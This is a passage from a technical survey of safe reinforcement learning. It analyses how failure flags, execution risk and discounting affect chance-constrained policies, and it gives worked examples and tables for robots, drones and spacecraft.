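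The flag at most doubles the number of states, and the extra computation can be small. Schmid and colleagues note that after a failure the best policy minimises only the ordinary running cost, such as fuel or time. They compute that policy once and reuse it while they adjust the weight on safety. Their method ran slightly faster than a 2015 method by Ono and others that penalises every unsafe step.

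A limit on the probability of any catastrophe does nothing to prevent more of them after the first. Suppose the warehouse robot has a 0.1% limit on the probability of hitting anyone in a run. After its first collision, the robot can drive at full speed for the rest of the run, because a second collision adds nothing to its cost. If 0.1% of runs include a collision and the robot hits 20 more people in each of those runs, the expected number of collisions is 0.001 × 21 = 0.021 per run, but the robot still meets its limit. A larger penalty doesn't help, because it multiplies a cost that is 0 after the first collision.

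Schmid and colleagues found this behaviour in their simulations. In one, a vehicle moved at constant speed under random disturbances, and its cost at each step was the square of its distance from a target point. It had to stay out of a restricted area for 20 steps with probability 90%. They tuned both methods to that level. Under the per-step penalty, a vehicle that strayed into the area left as fast as it could, while under the flag it kept driving through. The flag gave a lower average cost, 7,260 against 7,580, because once the vehicle had entered the area, the controller minimized only the distance cost.

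The difference grew when Schmid and colleagues placed the restricted area over the positions with the lowest cost. At a required safety of 60%, the flag method's cost was 4,122, against 5,822 for the method of Ono and others. At 10%, the costs were 1,522 and 4,113. Part of the older method's extra cost came from using the union bound to check safety. When Schmid and colleagues calculated the failure probability exactly but kept the per-step penalty, the cost at 10% was 3,330.

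Their fishery simulation shows the problem most clearly. The aim was to catch as much fish as possible in 100 steps while keeping the stock at 13 units or more throughout with probability 75%. Below 13 units, the stock had almost no chance of recovering, even if fishing stopped. The flag method caught 130 units and the per-step penalty 122, at the same safety level. Both policies used the permitted 25% risk to catch more fish. With the flag, the policy fished harder early on and, when the stock was in serious danger, tried to catch whatever was left. With the per-step penalty, the policy's strategy was to hold back until near the end and then crash the stock, when few steps remained to penalise.

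Even before any failure, when every safe action is expensive, the best policy under a chance constraint may deliberately take an action that will probably fail. The best strategy may also be to pick a policy at random once at the start, as in Omidi and colleagues' example. Schmid and colleagues prove that a mixture of two policies is enough. Suppose one policy is safe in 99% of runs, a cheaper one is safe in 80%, and the requirement is 95%. The mixture can use the cheaper policy in 21% of runs and still meet the requirement, even though each of those runs has a 20% chance of catastrophe.

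Schmid and colleagues call such policies potentially "controversial". They think the chance constraint suits systems that run repeatedly, return to the same starting state after a fixed number of steps, and have nothing left to protect once the constraint is violated. They don't recommend the per-step penalty as a fix because it doesn't solve the stated problem optimally and can produce behaviour that makes little sense.

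Some formulations also make what happens after failure irrelevant to the objective. Otsubo (2024), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, plans routes for a robot that may get permanently stuck. In one version of the objective, travel costs count only until the goal becomes unreachable, and a label in the state marks when that happens. After that, nothing the robot does affects its objective or its failure probability.

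### Simulators that stop at the first failure

Ending a simulated run at the first failure has a similar effect without any flag. The expected entry cost in the simulator is then the failure probability, and that number can be perfectly accurate. But the real system may keep running after a failure, so its expected number of failures is the failure probability multiplied by the average number of failures in runs that fail.

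The two methods also differ in what they teach the agent about acting after a failure. An agent trained with the flag learns that further failures add no cost. If the simulator stops at a failure instead, the agent never sees what comes afterwards, so its behaviour there depends on how its policy happens to generalise. It may be careful or reckless, and its training doesn't show which.

Ending the simulation at the first failure is realistic for some systems. *Vulcan* is motivated by an underwater vehicle exploring the oceans of Jupiter's moon Europa, where a collision could end the mission. *Approximability of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP* (2019) defines risky states as ones in which the agent can't act any further. But a delivery robot that has knocked someone over can usually still drive. Its simulation has to continue after the failure and assign a cost to later ones, which requires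 a model of the aftermath, possibly the hardest part of the system to simulate.

### Execution risk when the agent can't see the state

So far the agent has known whether it has failed. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), it receives only indirect observations, such as noisy sensor readings, and keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. *Risk-aware Path and Motion Planning for a Tethered Aerial Visual Assistant* (2020) describes how planners for POMDPs first treated risk as a unit cost for each violation and later bounded the probability of at least one violation.

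In *RAO\**, Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016) based the later approach on execution risk, which is the probability that the system is in F now or will enter it before the horizon, given what the agent has done and observed so far. Their planner searches over possible plans and discards a branch when even an optimistic estimate of its execution risk is too high. They tested it on restoring a power supply and on autonomous science agents.

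Execution risk, the probability of at least one violation, can differ from the expected cost when each violation has a cost of 1. For example, a robot might believe it has a 10% chance of being in a restricted area now and a 10% chance of being there at the next step. The expected cost is 0.2, but the execution risk depends on how the two steps are related. If the robot stands still, it is in the area at both steps or at neither, so the execution risk is 10%. If it moves to a place where the danger is independent of the danger at its current position, the execution risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%.

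The calculation therefore has to follow the runs that are still safe:

risk now = P(in F now) + P(not in F now) × (average risk from the next step on, given not in F now).

The planner needs a belief conditioned on no failure so far, as well as its ordinary belief. For the robot that stands still, this condition lowers the probability of failure at the next step from 10% to 0. With a unit cost per violation, the planner uses only the ordinary belief and adds up the failure probabilities at each step, which gives the expected number of failures.

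When the agent can see the state, the belief is unnecessary. *Vulcan* adopts Santana and colleagues' definition for this case and needs it only for histories without a failure, so only future steps matter. *Multi-Agent Chance-Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path with Application to Risk-Aware Intelligent Intersection* (2022) uses a similar definition for agents that share an intersection, with a union bound as an upper limit on the risk. Like the failure flag, execution risk doesn't count any failure after the first.

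### Which quantity to limit

A limit on the number of failures makes sense when each failure does about the same harm and the system carries on afterwards. The unit counted should match the harm. For blackouts, it is reasonable to assign a cost to every step in F, because each additional hour does more harm. For collisions, it is better to assign a cost to each entry into F. Over a long enough period, the acceptable number of collisions can exceed 1, as it does for a national road network, and the limit then gives no useful bound on the probability of at least one collision.

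A limit on the probability of failure is appropriate when a failure leaves nothing more to lose, such as the destruction of the only spacecraft, or when someone reliably shuts the system down after its first failure. A designer who can only limit the expected number of failed steps can set that limit to δ. This is only slightly stricter than limiting the probability when failures are brief and rarely repeat, but it can rule out nearly every useful policy when failures last for hundreds of steps.

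The warehouse robot needs both limits because the first collision matters and so does every later one. Once the state includes the flag, the failure probability and the expected number of collisions are both expected totals, so a linear program can include both limits, or a learning algorithm can adjust a separate weight for each. Suppose the limits are a 0.1% failure probability and 0.002 expected collisions per run. If the robot's failure probability is exactly 0.1%, it can average at most two collisions in the runs that have any.

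A robot that fails in only 0.01% of runs could average 20 collisions in those runs and still meet both limits. To guard against such runs, the designer has to limit the probability of more than, say, two collisions. Andriotis and Papakonstantinou describe the general form of this constraint, a single cost at the end of the horizon if the accumulated total has passed a threshold. For the robot, a counter with the values 0, 1, 2 and "more" would replace the yes/no flag, giving up to four times as many states as the original model.

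## How much of the failure probability does discounting hide?

Unlike repeated failures, which raise the expected cost, discounting lowers it, so a dangerous policy can meet the limit. Reinforcement learning algorithms usually discount future costs because discounted totals stay finite over unlimited time and are easier to estimate. How much risk discounting hides depends on when the failures happen.

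Suppose a run incurs an entry cost of 1 at the first failure time τ and no other cost. With a discount factor γ below 1, the run's total is γ^τ if it fails and 0 if it never does. The expected cost is therefore

E[γ^τ] = P(τ = 0) + γ P(τ = 1) + γ² P(τ = 2) + …

Without the powers of γ, this sum would be P(τ < ∞). Each power is at most 1, so the discounted cost never exceeds the failure probability. The two are equal only if no run can fail after step 0.

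For the controller that fails with probability p = 0.0001 at each step, the terms form a geometric series:

E[γ^τ] = pγ / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

With γ = 0.99, the expected discounted cost is 0.0098, so the controller meets a cost limit of 0.01 even though it is certain to fail eventually. If the designer assigns the cost to the step into F instead of the step out of it, the cost comes one step earlier and its expected discounted value is 0.0099, which also meets the limit.

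### Failing before a random clock stops the run

E[γ^τ] is itself a failure probability, but over a random horizon. Imagine a clock that runs independently of the system and stops the run after each step with probability 1 − γ. Let L be the last step before it stops. The run gets as far as step t only if the clock lets it continue t times, which has probability γ^t. A failure due at step τ therefore happens in time with probability γ^τ, and averaging over runs gives

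E[γ^τ] = P(τ ≤ L).

The average of L is γ / (1 − γ), which is 99 steps when γ = 0.99, or about ten seconds for a controller that acts ten times a second. The controller's average time to failure is 10,000 steps. Its discounted cost is the average of L divided by the sum of the two averages, 99 / (99 + 10,000) = 0.0098, which is close to its 1.0% chance of failing within 100 steps.

Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros (2009), in *Maximizing the Probability of Attaining a Target Prior to Extinction*, already used an independent geometric clock to interpret a discounted reward for reaching a target before entering an unsafe region, as when an aircraft must reach its destination without a collision. Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, apply the idea to an agent that must adapt to an unfamiliar task without breaking a safety rule.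 The agent earns 1 − γ, discounted, for every step on which it has not yet failed. They prove that the expected total is P(τ > L) = 1 − E[γ^τ], the probability that the run stays safe until the clock stops it.

A per-step cost gives the same number if failure is permanent. A system that enters F at step τ and never leaves has a discounted total of

γ^τ + γ^(τ+1) + γ^(τ+2) + … = γ^τ / (1 − γ).

Multiplying the discounted total cost by 1 − γ gives γ^τ. The legged robot in the survey by Kushwaha and colleagues incurs a cost of 1 at every step after a fall, so its discounted total can reach 100 at γ = 0.99. A limit of 25 on the expected total allows up to a 25% chance of falling before the clock stops. The survey's phrase "(discounted)" probability of failure can be read this way, but only after multiplying the total by 1 − γ.

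### An average over all horizons

Wagener, Boots and Cheng describe the same quantity without a clock in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*. In an appendix they prove that

E[γ^τ] = (1 − γ) × [P(τ ≤ 0) + γ P(τ ≤ 1) + γ² P(τ ≤ 2) + …].

The weights (1 − γ)γ^h add up to 1, so the right-hand side is a weighted average of the failure probabilities over every horizon h. The proof changes the order of summation. A failure at step t counts towards every horizon from t onwards, and the weights of those horizons add up to γ^t. (The main text of the paper counts failures only up to step h − 1 for each horizon h, which would make the average smaller by a factor of γ.)

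Short horizons have most of the weight in the average. At γ = 0.99, horizons below 100 steps have 63% of the weight, and horizons below 460 steps have 99%. The controller's failure probability over 10,000 steps is 63%, but horizons that long have almost no weight.

Wagener and colleagues call this requirement a chance constraint and the limit δ the tolerated failure probability. Both terms are accurate for the weighted average, but a reader could easily mistake δ for the chance of ever failing. Their safety guarantee also bounds only discounted cost. During training, their method replaces risky actions with those of a backup policy, and the learned policy's discounted cost is then at most the backup policy's plus an error ε from imperfect learning. A backup policy that always crashes after a few thousand steps has almost no discounted cost, so the guarantee would allow the learned policy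 to do the same.

### The incentive to postpone failure

Suppose a spacecraft has a leaking valve, and losing the craft has a cost of 1. Repairing the valve carries a 2% risk of losing the craft at step 1, and after a successful repair the craft is safe forever. If the agent ignores the leak, the leak destroys the craft at step 1,000. With γ = 0.99, the repair has an expected discounted cost of 0.02 × 0.99 = 0.0198, and ignoring the leak has a discounted cost of 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. A limit of 0.01 on expected discounted cost therefore forbids the repair but allows the agent to ignore the leak, even though the craft is then certain to be destroyed.

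| Policy | Probability of ever failing | Discounted cost | Meets the limit of 0.01? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% risk at step 1, then safe | 2% | 0.0198 | No |
| Certain failure at step 458 | 100% | 0.01002 | No |
| Certain failure at step 459 | 100% | 0.0099 | Yes |
| 0.01% risk at every step | 100% | 0.0098 | Yes |
| Certain failure at step 1,000 | 100% | 0.00004 | Yes |

If the agent may choose at random, it can repair the valve in about half of all runs and still meet the limit. Its true probability of losing the craft is then about 51%.

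Replacing the limit with a penalty doesn't remove the incentive. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent that learns to stay safe gets a reward of 1 for each safe step and a penalty of 1 / (1 − γ) on failure. The total for a run that fails at step τ is

(1 − 2γ^τ) / (1 − γ),

so the run's timing affects the total only through γ^τ. At γ = 0.99, a run that never fails earns 100 and a run that fails at step 1,000 earns 99.991. An agent with noisy estimates could hardly tell them apart.

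What the discounted cost does guarantee is a minimum average time to failure. The same paper derives such a bound with Jensen's inequality, and for the entry cost it becomes

E[τ] ≥ log E[γ^τ] / log γ.

A policy that meets a limit of 0.01 at γ = 0.99 therefore lasts at least 458 steps on average. The bound is exact for a policy that always fails at the same step. For the controller, the bound is 460 steps, far below the true average of 10,000.

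A larger penalty can counteract the discounting if the designer knows how far ahead a failure may lie. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) gives the agent a reward of −C at every step after it enters an unsafe state, which it can never leave. Its best policy always takes safe actions if

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H* − r_max,

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest ordinary rewards and H* is the number of steps by which the violation can lag behind the action that makes it unavoidable. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed 0.11 for a lag of 10 steps, 1.7 for 100 steps and about 23,000 for 1,000 steps. The result assumes that a safe action is available. The spacecraft has none, since even the repair is risky.

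Postponing failure can help, because someone may notice a leak or a rescue may become possible in the meantime. But the agent should then model the rescue and its probability. Discounting is equivalent to assuming that the danger ends with probability 1 − γ at every step, whether or not a rescue is possible.

### Why discounting is cautious about goals

The same formula is useful when the event is something the agent wants. Suppose N is the number of steps it takes to reach a target. Then E[γ^N] is at most the probability of ever reaching it, so any underestimate is cautious, unlike when the event is a failure.

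Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, use this to train a backup policy that brings a robot back to a small region where a simple controller is known to keep it safe. A run that arrives safely after N steps is worth β^N, where β is the discount factor, and any other run is worth 0. Earlier arrival therefore scores higher. This suits their safety guarantee, which covers only states from which the robot gets back within a fixed time. In a simulated quadrotor task, the robot could recover from 84% of relevant states with the learned policy and 60% with a hand-designed one, although the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the discount.

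*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses the same expectation to measure how hard an agent has made it to return to an earlier state. Without discounting, the measure registers only irreversible changes. Discounting is meant to make it also register changes that take time to undo, such as moving an object that the agent could move back.

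Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, compute the set of starting states from which a system without randomness can reach a target and avoid failure on the way. They also interpret γ as the probability that the run continues. A run that ends before the system reaches the target counts as unsuccessful, so the computed set is never larger than the true one. They point out that the earlier method for safety alone has no such guarantee, because it counts a run that ends early without a failure as safe. *λ-Reachability* (2026), on the safety of humanoid robots, uses the earlier method's equation and interprets γ the same way.

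### When discounting does no harm

Sometimes the discount factor describes a real chance that a system is taken out of service. Suppose a company reviews its robots once a week and replaces each one with probability 1%, regardless of how well it is working. If one step is a week and γ = 0.99, E[γ^τ] is exactly the probability that a robot fails while in service.

This requires the end of service to be independent of the danger, and the chance of replacement to stay the same from week to week. The first condition fails if the company withdraws robots that look unsteady, or if a robot works until it finishes a job and can take longer by being careful. A fixed schedule violates the second, and the discounted cost can then be higher or lower than the probability of failure in service. Suppose the company retires every robot after step 100. A robot that would fail at step 150 is retired before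 it fails, but its discounted cost is 0.22. One that fails at step 80 does so in service, yet its discounted cost is only 0.45.

In theory, discounting also does no harm when the limit is zero, meaning that the designer accepts no risk of failure. For any γ between 0 and 1, each term in the sum for E[γ^τ] is γ^t, which is positive, times P(τ = t). The sum is therefore 0 exactly when P(τ = t) is 0 for every t, that is, when the probability of ever failing is 0.

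In practice an algorithm has to estimate the cost. At γ = 0.99, a failure that is certain to happen at step 10,000 has a discounted cost of about 2 × 10^−44, which is too small to distinguish from 0 with any learned estimate. Li and colleagues want their agent to stay safe indefinitely, but they train it to keep the discounted safety value above 1 − δ, with a small positive δ for numerical stability. At the same γ, a δ of 0.001 would allow a failure that is certain to happen at step 688. Their reported tests count unsafe steps within episodes, so they wouldn't reveal a failure after an episode ends.

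### Raising γ towards 1

For any fixed policy, the discounted cost approaches the failure probability as γ approaches 1. This cost is a weighted average of the failure probabilities at different horizons, and the horizons below any number n have a total weight of 1 − γ^n. As γ approaches 1, that total shrinks to 0 and the weight shifts to long horizons, where the failure probability is close to its final value. Li and colleagues use this argument to prove the convergence for the probability of staying safe.

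The convergence can be slow. The next table shows it for the controller, along with the number of passes that guarantees an algorithm's largest estimation error shrinks to a hundredth of its starting value. Each pass updates the estimates for all states and multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

| γ | Clock's average, in steps | Controller's discounted cost | Passes to cut the error 100-fold |
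|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.0009 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.0098 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 0.091 | 4,603 |
| 0.9999 | 9,999 | 0.50 | 46,050 |
| 0.99999 | 99,999 | 0.91 | about 460,000 |

At γ = 1, applying the recursion for the failure probability is not guaranteed to shrink the error in an estimate, and the recursion may have several solutions. Suppose a robot has parked in a safe state that it never leaves. Its undiscounted risk has to satisfy ρ = ρ, which is true of any number, so an algorithm that starts with a wrong estimate may keep it. With discounting, the equation becomes ρ = γρ, and the only solution is 0.

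Discounting also makes the result less sensitive to errors in the model. If the controller's true failure probability per step is 0 instead of 0.0001, its probability of ever failing drops from 1 to 0, while its discounted cost at γ = 0.99 drops only from 0.0098 to 0. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) makes this point for requirements in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "never enter F". It concludes that an agent can learn near-optimal policies for discounted requirements from a limited amount of experience, which is impossible in general for undiscounted ones. But the same insensitivity hides the small risk per step that usually causes a long-running system to fail.

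No γ below 1 is close enough to 1 for every system. A controller with a constant risk of failure per step has a discounted cost of 0.01 when its average life is 99 times the clock's average. That life is 9,801 steps at γ = 0.99 and about 990,000 steps at γ = 0.9999. At any γ below 1, a controller of this kind that lasts longer on average meets the 1% limit but is still certain to fail eventually.

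Changing the reward doesn't solve the problem. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves this for an agent that has to maximise its probability of ever reaching a target. In the proof, the agent chooses between an action that reaches the target quickly but sometimes fails and one that always reaches it eventually but may take very long. The second action is better. But for any discounted reward, even one that depends on the whole history, there are transition probabilities for which the first action scores higher, because most of the discounted reward comes from the early steps. The paper notes that, with small changes, the proof also works for safety.

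A designer who knows the system may be able to find a γ that works. A small system has finitely many policies that always take the same action in the same state, and the discounted cost of each one converges as γ approaches 1, so some γ is accurate enough for all of them. But no fixed γ works for all policies with memory, because such a policy can wait long enough before causing a failure to make its discounted cost as close to 0 as one likes.

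In *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) study agents of this kind, which can't observe the state and need memory. They apply a penalty of 1 only on the first failure, and discount it because existing planners require that. They state that for any tolerance ε, some discount factor makes the discounted value accurate enough. But some policies wait before failing, so this is true only if the discount factor can depend on the policy.

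Their method doesn't rely on the approximation for safety. The planner only proposes actions, which the method uses to build a candidate controller. A separate program then calculates that controller's undiscounted probability of staying safe forever. In their example, a robot on a 4 × 3 grid can't tell apart cells of the same colour and has to stay safe with a probability above 0.7. The program rejected the first candidate, which always moved right and had a probability of about 0.66 of leaving the grid within four steps. It accepted a second candidate, whose probability of staying safe was 0.729. Geibel and Wysotzki likewise used their discounted risk only for learning.

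### Failures that recur

The expected discounted number of failed steps can be below or above the failure probability. Suppose a system fails once, for 50 steps, in 1% of runs. Each failed step costs 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.99.

| Step at which the failure starts | Failure probability | Expected discounted count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.39 |
| 366 | 1% | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.000017 |

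The discounted count gives early failures too much weight because each one lasts 50 steps, and late failures too little because of the discount. The two errors cancel for a failure that starts at step 366. The first system would therefore exceed a limit of 0.01 on the discounted count and the third would meet it, although both have the same failure probability.

Multiplying the count by 1 − γ, as for a permanent failure, removes the overestimate but gives the probability that the system is in F when the clock stops, rather than E[γ^τ], the probability that it has failed by then. For the failure that starts at step 1, the first probability is 0.0039 and the second is 0.0099, because in most runs with a failure the system has already recovered when the clock stops.

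## How can a discounted limit be tightened to guarantee a failure probability?

A designer who discounts costs can still guarantee a failure probability by lowering the cost limit far enough. The required limit depends on the discount factor and the horizon. With the common discount factor of 0.99 and a horizon of 1,000 steps, the limit is so small that an agent could hardly check whether it meets the limit.

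### Why designers discount costs anyway

Discounting makes learning more stable because every pass shrinks the largest estimation error and the update has exactly one solution. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves both properties for an agent that faces an adversarial disturbance. In *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, Castellano and Min (2024) find that the undiscounted update has a spurious solution even in deterministic systems, where an agent either can or can't avoid failure forever from each state.

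An algorithm could instead learn from the total cost of complete runs, without relying on its own estimate for the next state. But *λ-Reachability* notes that these totals vary a lot, and that the agent can't learn from a run until the run ends. Discounting reduces the variation because distant steps get little weight.

Using one discount factor for everything is also convenient. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), which introduced a widely used algorithm, discounts the reward and every cost by the same γ. Under mild conditions, some optimal policy is then memoryless, choosing actions from the current state alone, so the algorithm can ignore all other policies. Mestres and colleagues give a practical reason to discount, which is that it worked better than not discounting in their robot experiments.

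### Lowering the limit by a factor of γ^T

Suppose a run has a cost of 1 at the first failure time τ and no other cost. If the run fails by step T, its discounted cost is γ^τ, which is at least γ^T. Averaging over runs gives E[γ^τ] ≥ γ^T × P(τ ≤ T), so

P(τ ≤ T) ≤ γ^(−T) × E[γ^τ].

This is Markov's inequality with a = γ^T. A limit of δγ^T on the discounted cost therefore guarantees that the probability of failure within T steps is at most δ. The factor γ^(−T) is 1 divided by the probability that a run reaches step T under the random clock. The bound also holds if every failed step costs 1, because a run that fails by step T still costs at least γ^T.

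The table below gives the limits for a horizon of 1,000 steps and a target of 1%. The last column assumes a controller that has a constant risk per step and just meets the limit.

| γ | γ^(−1,000) | Discounted cost limit | Controller's failure probability within 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 23,164 | 0.00000043 | 0.0004% |
| 0.999 | 2.7 | 0.0037 | 0.37% |
| 0.9999 | 1.1 | 0.0090 | 0.09% |

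The bound is exact for a policy whose failures all happen at step 1,000. At γ = 0.99, it is much too strict for a controller that can fail at any time, because the limit has to allow for the worst possible timing. To meet the limit, such a controller would need a failure probability less than 1/2,000 of the target.

The controller's failure probability is lower at γ = 0.9999 than at 0.999, although the correction is smaller. This is because the discounted cost covers unlimited time, and a γ closer to 1 gives more weight to failures after step 1,000, which the target doesn't count. If the designer stops adding up costs at step 1,000, the failure probability can be 0.58% at γ = 0.999 and 0.95% at γ = 0.9999.

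The corrected limit also bounds the probability of failure at other horizons. At γ = 0.99, the bound doubles about every 69 steps. A limit that guarantees at most a 1% probability of failure by step 1,000 also guarantees at most 0.007% by step 500 and 7.5% by step 1,200. By step 1,459 it guarantees nothing, because a policy that is certain to fail at that step meets the limit.

Estimating such a small cost is also hard. At γ = 0.99, a policy that fails at step 1,000 in 1% of runs has a discounted cost of 0.00000043, and one that fails then in 10% of runs has 0.0000043. A learned estimate would have to distinguish these two values, even though a single failure early in a run can have a discounted cost of almost 1.

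### A guarantee up to a chosen time

Paternain and colleagues prove a similar result for systems that may fail more than once. In their Theorem 2, the agent earns a discounted reward of 1 for each safe step over unlimited time. A run that is always safe earns 1/(1 − γ). The theorem requires an expected total of at least

1/(1 − γ) − γ^T δ,

which is the same as limiting the expected discounted number of unsafe steps to γ^T δ. Up to step T, the probability of being unsafe at each step has a weight of at least γ^T in this number. The sum of those probabilities is therefore at most δ, and by the union bound the failure probability within T steps is at most δ too. The theorem guarantees nothing after step T.

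As in their undiscounted theorem, Paternain and colleagues assume that a much safer policy exists, with a probability of at most

γ^T (1 − γ) δ

of ever failing. The factor 1 − γ covers the worst case, in which the failure starts at step 0 and never ends, so that its discounted number of unsafe steps is 1/(1 − γ). With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and T = 1,000, the assumed probability is about 4 × 10^−9, or one run in 230 million. The target is only one failure in 100 runs, and only for the first 1,000 steps.

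The assumption is weakest when γ = T/(T + 1), which is about 0.999 here. The assumed policy may then fail in one run in 270,000. At γ = 0.9999 it may fail in only one run in 1.1 million, because a permanent failure has a discounted total of up to 10,000. The undiscounted theorem for runs of a fixed length assumes a failure probability of about one in 100,000.

A designer who knows that failure is permanent can relax the limit. The discounted number of unsafe steps is then E[γ^τ] / (1 − γ), so a limit of γ^T δ / (1 − γ) is enough, which is 100 times the original limit at γ = 0.99. If failures can end, the designer can get the same effect by using a flag to record whether a failure has occurred and assigning a cost only to the first one.

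### Systems that never restart

Theorem 2 applies to runs from a given starting state, and estimating the totals normally means returning to that state after each run. Calvo-Fullana, Chamon and Paternain (2021), in *Towards Safe Continuing Task Reinforcement Learning*, consider systems that can't be reset safely or easily. Their algorithm lets the system run for a random number of steps, estimates reward and safety from the state the system has reached, and then updates the policy and the weight on safety.

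They prove that these updates still point in a useful direction if the system would visit similar states whether it started from its current position or from the original start. The closer the policy is to the best one, the more similar those visits must be. The theorem covers only the direction of the updates, so it doesn't guarantee safety during training.

Their Proposition 1 restates Theorem 2 for this setting, but the limit printed there is too loose, and the one in Theorem 2 is correct. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and T = 1,000, the printed limit would let the expected discounted number of unsafe steps be almost 1. A policy that is unsafe at step 1 of every run, and at no other step, has a discounted number of 0.99, so it would meet the printed limit yet fail every time.

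For a system that never restarts, T steps may also be a short time. A controller that acts ten times a second completes 1,000 steps in under two minutes. If the designer measures the policy again from the states the system has reached by step T, and it still meets the limit, the guarantee covers another T steps, but the bound on the total risk doubles to 2δ. With δ = 0.01, the bound reaches 100% after 100 periods of 1,000 steps, which take this controller less than three hours.

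### Discounting the allowance too

Mestres and colleagues build the tightened limit into the cost. They subtract an allowance of δ/(T + 1) from the cost at every step and require the expected total over steps 0 to T to be at most 0. With discounting, both the costs and the allowance shrink over time.

Let U_t be 1 if the system is unsafe at step t and 0 otherwise. The proof of their Proposition 4 has three steps.

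1. Moving the allowance to the other side of the limit gives E[Σ γ^t U_t] ≤ δ/(T + 1) × Σ γ^t, where both sums run from step 0 to step T.
2. Each weight γ^t is at least γ^T, so the undiscounted expected number of unsafe steps, E[Σ U_t], is at most γ^(−T) × E[Σ γ^t U_t].
3. By the union bound, the failure probability is at most E[Σ U_t].

Together these give

P(τ ≤ T) ≤ δ × κ(γ), where κ(γ) = (1 + γ^(−1) + γ^(−2) + … + γ^(−T)) / (T + 1).

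The factor κ(γ) is the average of γ^(−k) for k from 0 to T. It equals 1 without discounting. For T = 1,000, it is about 1.7 at γ = 0.999 and about 2,300 at γ = 0.99. If the designer aims for a failure probability of 1%, the proposition guarantees at most 1.7% in the first case and gives no useful bound in the second. At γ = 0.999, a policy that fails only at the last step, in 1.7% of runs, reaches the bound exactly.

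At γ = 0.99, κ is a tenth of γ^(−T), because discounting also reduces the total allowance to a tenth. To guarantee a failure probability of at most δ, Mestres and colleagues divide the allowance by κ(γ). The expected discounted number of unsafe steps is then at most δγ^T. This is the same limit as in Theorem 2, except that the sum ends at step T.

### The humanoid and the drone

Mestres and colleagues used their cost to train a humanoid robot to walk, squat and crawl, and a small drone to fly to changing targets without hitting obstacles. Unsafe states included the walking robot leaning too far and the drone coming within 10 centimetres of an obstacle. At each update, their method computes the step that PPO, a standard learning algorithm, would take. It takes that step if it meets a condition meant to keep the safety cost within its limit, and otherwise takes a safer one.

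In simulation, the walking robot violated its constraints much less often with the method than with PPO alone, and eventually earned similar rewards. On squatting, the method was safer and earned more than the algorithm from *Constrained Policy Optimization*. It was also safer than a version of PPO that adjusts the penalty weight λ during training, and performed similarly. PPO with a well-chosen fixed penalty did about as well, but the right penalty differed between tasks. The drone's violation rate stayed low throughout training, and the real drone avoided obstacles and stayed within its arena.

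Proposition 4 can't explain these results. All the experiments used γ = 0.99. The humanoid's runs lasted 500 steps with δ = 0.1, so κ is about 30 and the bound on the failure probability is 300%. The drone's runs lasted 1,000 steps with δ = 0.05, so the bound is over 10,000%.

Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are loose compared with the safety they achieved. They also used fewer runs per update than their theorems require and larger update steps than the theorems allow. Their learned estimates have biases that they can't bound tightly, and the height limit for crawling changed during training.

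Discounting may have done little harm because of how they estimated the safety cost. They used segments of 24 or 32 steps and averaged the future cost over all the states in a segment, instead of measuring it only from the start of a run. If the segments cover all parts of a run evenly, a failure at step 900 counts about as much as one at step 10, so the method roughly enforces the undiscounted limit of δ/(T + 1) on the share of unsafe time. For the drone, that limit is one step in 20,000. The drawback is that the method doesn't link an action to failures after its segment ends, which for the drone is at most a quarter of a second after the action.

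### Raising γ during training

Designers can also start training with a small γ, for stability, and raise it towards 1 as the estimates improve. The comparison method in *λ-Reachability* raises γ from 0.9 to 0.99. Any guarantee then depends on the final γ. A final γ of 0.99 still leaves a correction factor of 23,000 for a horizon of 1,000 steps. Reducing the factor to 1.1 would require a final γ of 0.9999, where the estimates converge much more slowly.

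*λ-Reachability* points out that the same γ determines both how stable training is and how accurate the result is. Its method uses a separate parameter for each. The agent looks ahead a random number of steps and records the worst safety reading along the way. It uses its estimate for the state it reaches only some of the time, and less often the further it has looked. Leaving the estimate out at random keeps the update stable without a discount factor. A second parameter sets how far the agent looks ahead, which averaged 100 steps in the main experiments.

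On simulated and real humanoid robots, this method identified safe states more accurately than the comparison method. But it learns the worst future safety reading, not a probability of failure, and it reaches the undiscounted value only in the limit as the look-ahead becomes infinite.

### Leaving the cost undiscounted

A designer can also discount the reward but not the cost, as Geibel and Wysotzki did in their grid experiment. If the first failure has a cost of 1, the expected cost equals the failure probability, so the limit needs no correction. But the best policy may no longer be memoryless.

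Suppose a robot can either wait or do a dangerous job at each step. The job earns a reward of 1 and has a 0.1% chance of destroying the robot. Rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step, and the probability of ever losing the robot must be at most 1%.

| Policy | Probability of ever failing | Expected discounted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always wait | 0% | 0 |
| Decide at the start to work forever, with probability 1%, or else always wait | 1% | 0.9 |
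| Do ten jobs, then always wait | 0.996% | 9.5 |
| Do a job at a random 10% of steps | 100% | 10 |

As in Omidi and colleagues' example, the only acceptable memoryless policy is to wait forever. Doing ten jobs right away is much better because early rewards are worth more, while a failure counts the same whenever it happens. The policy has to depend on how many steps have passed, although the robot is in the same state each time. If the designer also discounts the cost by 0.99, the last policy meets the 1% limit.

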